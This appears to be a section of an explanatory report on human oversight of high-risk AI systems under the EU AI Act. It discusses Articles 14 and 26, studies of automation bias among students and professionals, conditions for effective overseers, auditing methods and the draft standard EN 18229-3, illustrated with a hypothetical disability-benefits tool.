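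*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) similarly argues that responsibility should not rest only with judges, because they may lack full control over the systems they use. It recommends dedicated oversight bodies that deal with both a system's design and the review of its results. Both studies are about courts, but the reasoning also applies to benefits decisions, where a central unit would see more cases than any one caseworker and could press the vendor to fix the system.

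Article 26(2) permits this arrangement, because it requires suitable people but does not require one person to do everything. The arrangement would suit a national agency, but a municipality with four caseworkers could hardly staff a separate unit and would want to share one with its neighbours or hire a specialist firm. Griesel and Matschak asked in 2024 whether a deployer may assign oversight to third parties, and the adopted wording of Article 26 does not settle the question.

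## What does preventing or minimising risk require of the people who oversee?

Under Article 14(2) of the AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, human oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These are risks that may arise when a high-risk system is used as intended or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements for these systems.

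### Which risks count

If the agency's disability tool sometimes awards people slightly too much money, that is mainly a budget problem, which Article 14(2) probably does not cover. But it does cover threats to the right to equal treatment, such as the tool underrating applicants with mental illnesses.

Article 14(2) does not list human autonomy among the things oversight must protect. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) note in *Better together?* that scholars, including Enqvist, often describe oversight as a way to protect people's self-determination, but the Act ties oversight to risk. This could matter to an applicant who wants to explain her situation to a person, because an agency whose tool rarely caused harm might satisfy Article 14(2) without giving her that chance. Oversight could still protect autonomy as part of a fundamental right such as dignity, but somebody would have to identify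 a risk to that right. Corrêa and colleagues similarly argue that oversight must address biased outputs because it must reduce risks to fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination.

Enqvist seems to see a broader purpose than the one in Article 14(2). In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) quote her 2023 article on human-centred technology, which she says should meet human needs, safeguard individual rights and increase well-being. They also cite her for the hope that people will bring ethical considerations and social norms into decisions. An agency could reduce the listed risks without achieving this broader purpose.

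The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The disability tool may be meant only to help officials prepare a case, but busy officials could easily start treating its estimate as the decision. Article 14(2) covers such misuse, so a provider cannot excuse weak oversight measures by saying that staff ignored the manual. Overseers also have to watch how their colleagues use the tool, because a stop button is little help when the software works correctly but people use it for the wrong purpose.

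The other requirements that Article 14(2) mentions concern risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for deployers, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The words "in particular" mean that oversight matters most for the risks that remain after these requirements are applied, but is not limited to those risks. A provider that knows about a fault should therefore fix it if it can, rather than leave it for an official to catch. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) warns that organisations may test their systems less thoroughly if they expect people to catch the mistakes. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. The provider relied on oncologists to notice, but many of them lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

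Leaving the remaining risks to overseers also gives them the hardest part of the work. If the other requirements succeed, the obvious errors are gone and overseers have to find rare and subtle ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes, noting that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine.

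### An aim or a result?

The words "shall aim to" do not require a particular result. No overseer can prevent every harm, and "minimise" allows for some to remain. But if good intentions were enough, the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) would mean very little. Sterz and colleagues read the two paragraphs together and conclude that oversight measures must be capable of reducing risk and must reach a minimum level of effectiveness. This seems the best reading. The provider and the agency would not break the rule every time oversight missed a harmful error, but they could not rely on measures that do nothing to reduce risk.

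The Act does not set that minimum level as a number. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting human oversight and other controls to how severe and uncertain the risks are. An invented example shows why severity has to be part of the test. Suppose the disability tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The overseer corrects 30 of these but wrongly overrides 20 correct outputs, leaving 50 − 30 + 20 = 40 errors. Oversight has lowered the error rate from 5 to 4 percent, but the overseer introduced 20 of the remaining errors.

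The agency cannot tell from the count alone whether it has reduced risk, because risk also depends on severity. If each of the 30 corrected errors would have delayed a payment by a day, and each of the 20 new ones denies benefits to someone who qualifies, the agency has fewer errors but has probably done more harm.

The result also depends on how accurate the tool is. This overseer catches 60 percent of the wrong outputs and overrides about 2 percent of the right ones. Suppose an update reduces the tool's errors to 10 in 1,000 and she keeps working as before. She would correct 6 errors but create about 21, leaving about 25, so her interventions would now make the results worse. An agency that checked its oversight before the update would have to check it again afterwards, and might need to tell her to intervene less often.

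### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The wording in the 2021 proposal was only "as appropriate to the circumstances", so the adopted text gives a provider more room to argue that a measure would cost too much for the risk involved. Some of the listed abilities also changed.

| Ability | 2021 proposal | Adopted Act |
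|---|---|---|
| **Understand and monitor** | Fully understand the system's capacities and limitations, so that overseers can address problems as soon as possible | Properly understand the relevant ones; no mention of speed |
| **Watch for automation bias** | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on outputs | Essentially the same |
| **Interpret outputs** | Take into account the system's characteristics and the available tools | Available tools are only an example of what to consider |
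| **Decline or override** | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Essentially the same |
| **Intervene or stop** | Intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure | The system must also come to a halt in a safe state |

The softer wording about speed could matter a lot. If an official discovers in March that the tool has misjudged applicants since January, the official has detected a malfunction, but too late for anyone who has missed two months' rent. The stop requirement became stricter, which makes sense for systems that can cause harm by stopping abruptly, such as one that controls a machine.

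Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as a loose collection of items that vary widely in detail, from a concrete stop button to an understanding of the system's limitations, which could mean almost anything. They also find it odd that the list names automation bias, since exhaustion, low motivation and many other biases can impair oversight too. The list also omits the system's input. An official may interpret an estimate correctly and be able to override it easily, but still not know that the tool calculated it from an outdated medical certificate.

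The item on automation bias is also modest, since being aware of the bias is easier than resisting it.

### Two people for one match

The 2021 proposal already included the two-person check on biometric matches in Article 14(5). The adopted version adds that the two people must verify the match separately and have the necessary competence, training and authority.

Separate checks are useful because a second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts one in five false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one false match in 25. If both trust the similarity score on the screen, they may make the same mistakes, in which case the second check adds almost nothing. Article 14(5) does not specify whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer.

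The final text also adds an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where the two-person rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception may remove the check where a mistake would be especially serious.

### How well do people correct machines?

The economist Marina Chugunova and Daniela Sele tested whether people improve automated recommendations, and summarised the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose the human estimates so that both sources gave almost identical advice,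 and told the students that the two were equally accurate on average.

When students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate, though the loss was not statistically significant for advice from the algorithm. The students were also less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. If officials behaved the same way, the 20 errors that the overseer missed in the invented example would tend to be the biggest.

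The experiment has limits as evidence about Article 14. The students were not experts in predicting test results, they had only a short profile of each case, and nobody lost a benefit because of their mistakes. Oxford Law Blogs notes that the result probably depends on the overseer's expertise and access to information. For example, a caseworker who can telephone an applicant may have information that the tool lacks.

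The EDPS describes 2025 work by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received no recommendations, some received them from a system designed to reduce bias, and others received them from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. This is stronger evidence than the student experiment because it tested people in a professional role on discrimination, which Article 14(2) covers. It suggests that an employer cannot rely on staff to filter out unfair outputs when its own interests conflict with fairness.

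Medical studies suggest that expertise does not solve the problem either. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, incorrect recommendations for antidepressants did damage when they came with simple, easy-to-read explanations. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies on overseers being able to interpret outputs, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

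Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which people caught errors by automated systems, and research on how to help them do so. Practice with deliberate errors can make people better at spotting real ones. An agency can also have officials form their own view before they see the tool's output. Research suggests that making people think about a case first reduces overreliance, though they like the system less. Another method has the system offer a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person picks from them. For certain tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose freely.

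The evidence shows that giving someone the power to override a system can make decisions worse, so an agency has little reason to assume that its own oversight arrangement reduces risk until it has checked. The evidence does not show that human oversight always fails.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk and propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and choose the right response. She also needs self-control, so that she can decide on an action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

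The first three conditions also make up the paper's definition of moral responsibility, which it warns against treating as a legal definition. An official who had no time to examine a file, or no real power to reject the estimate, was not an effective overseer, and by this definition she was not morally responsible for stopping the harm either. If an organisation puts a powerless person in charge of oversight, it gets no protection and cannot fairly blame that person.

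A list of overseers' formal powers can be misleading, because they may be unable to use those powers in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. According to the EDPS, advisers could officially change a person's group, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

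Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14(4) reflects their conditions fairly well, except for overseers' intentions, which the Act barely addresses. The powers to override and stop a system correspond to causal power and self-control, while understanding the system and interpreting its output correspond to epistemic access. Australia's Robodebt scheme showed why the gap on intentions matters. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy and many employees processed notices without a proper review.

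The four conditions are more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for certifying that it works. An overseer needs "sufficient" power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately let the context determine how much that is. They suggest 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, including time pressure, training and conflicting roles, which an agency can at least check for problems. For example, a hiring manager who must both choose the strongest candidates and correct unfairness may find that the two duties conflict.

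Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Laux proposes building distrust of overseers into the institutions around them, much as democracies limit and check the people who hold power. For example, a benefits agency might have a second official review a random sample of decisions, rotate the people who oversee the tool, or publish how often they override it.

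This approach deals with intentions better than Article 14 does, because it doesn't depend on finding people who are conscientious and stay that way. But it costs more, and the second official also needs time and information. If she only confirms that her colleague clicked the right button, she adds little oversight.

The EDPS also gives organisations much of the responsibility. It recommends that overseers have enough time for review, decent working conditions and protection from retaliation if they override a system. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it thinks the deployer should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself and organise oversight accordingly. It wants systems to flag cases they are poorly equipped to handle, such as a welfare application with contradictory income records. This would help an official decide which cases to spend her time on, provided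 the system can detect them.

### How can anyone check?

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum describe how an auditor could use a checklist or an empirical test to assess human oversight. With a checklist, the auditor might check whether the overseer has received training and been told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, the overseer would monitor the system for a set period while the auditor measured whether she noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode them correctly.

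The overseer in the invented example could pass the checklist both before and after the update. Only the empirical test would reveal that she had begun to create more errors than she corrected. But such tests need specialists and money, and the results from one office may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example after every update or change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest running an empirical test only when the checklist result is unclear. That would be cheaper, but it would miss arrangements that clearly pass the checklist and still fail in practice.

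For some risks, testers cannot agree on the right answer. Fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so a tester must choose one before counting unfair outputs. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choice afterwards as the best possible. *Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the draft Act, proposed that Article 14 itself acknowledge that people often struggle to assess algorithmic recommendations, and called for empirical tests of whether oversight prevents harm. The adopted article mentions automation bias but does not require such tests.

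A technical standard could still introduce one. The planned standard EN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, still listed it under a title covering all three in December 2025. EN 18229-1 now covers only logging, according to the catalogue of the German standards institute, DIN (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Human oversight has its own draft, EN 18229-3, which DIN published on 7 August 2026 for comment until 7 October.

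The table of contents that DIN provides includes a section on testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness that Article 14(4) mentions. The draft also covers reaction times, overloaded overseers, situations in which people cannot technically intervene in real time, and the independence of reviewers in biometric identification. Another section concerns limits on residual risk when the deployer carries out the oversight measures. Depending on its wording, this section could restrict how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer, which would address part of Enqvist's concern.

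Providers cannot rely on the draft yet. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted special measures in October 2025 to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, but the European Parliament still listed most of the standards as unfinished that October. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the bodies write the remaining standards.

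The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Under the draft, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so an agency cannot escape the requirements by having an official approve every output. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act* says that the Commission planned to develop guidance on the high-risk requirements during 2026. In the meantime, AESIA's guideline offers practical recommendations, but following them does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

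Sterz and colleagues point out that, even with that presumption, a court may have to decide whether a particular arrangement meets the effectiveness requirement in Article 14(1), and a standard that followed the list of abilities too literally might not meet it.
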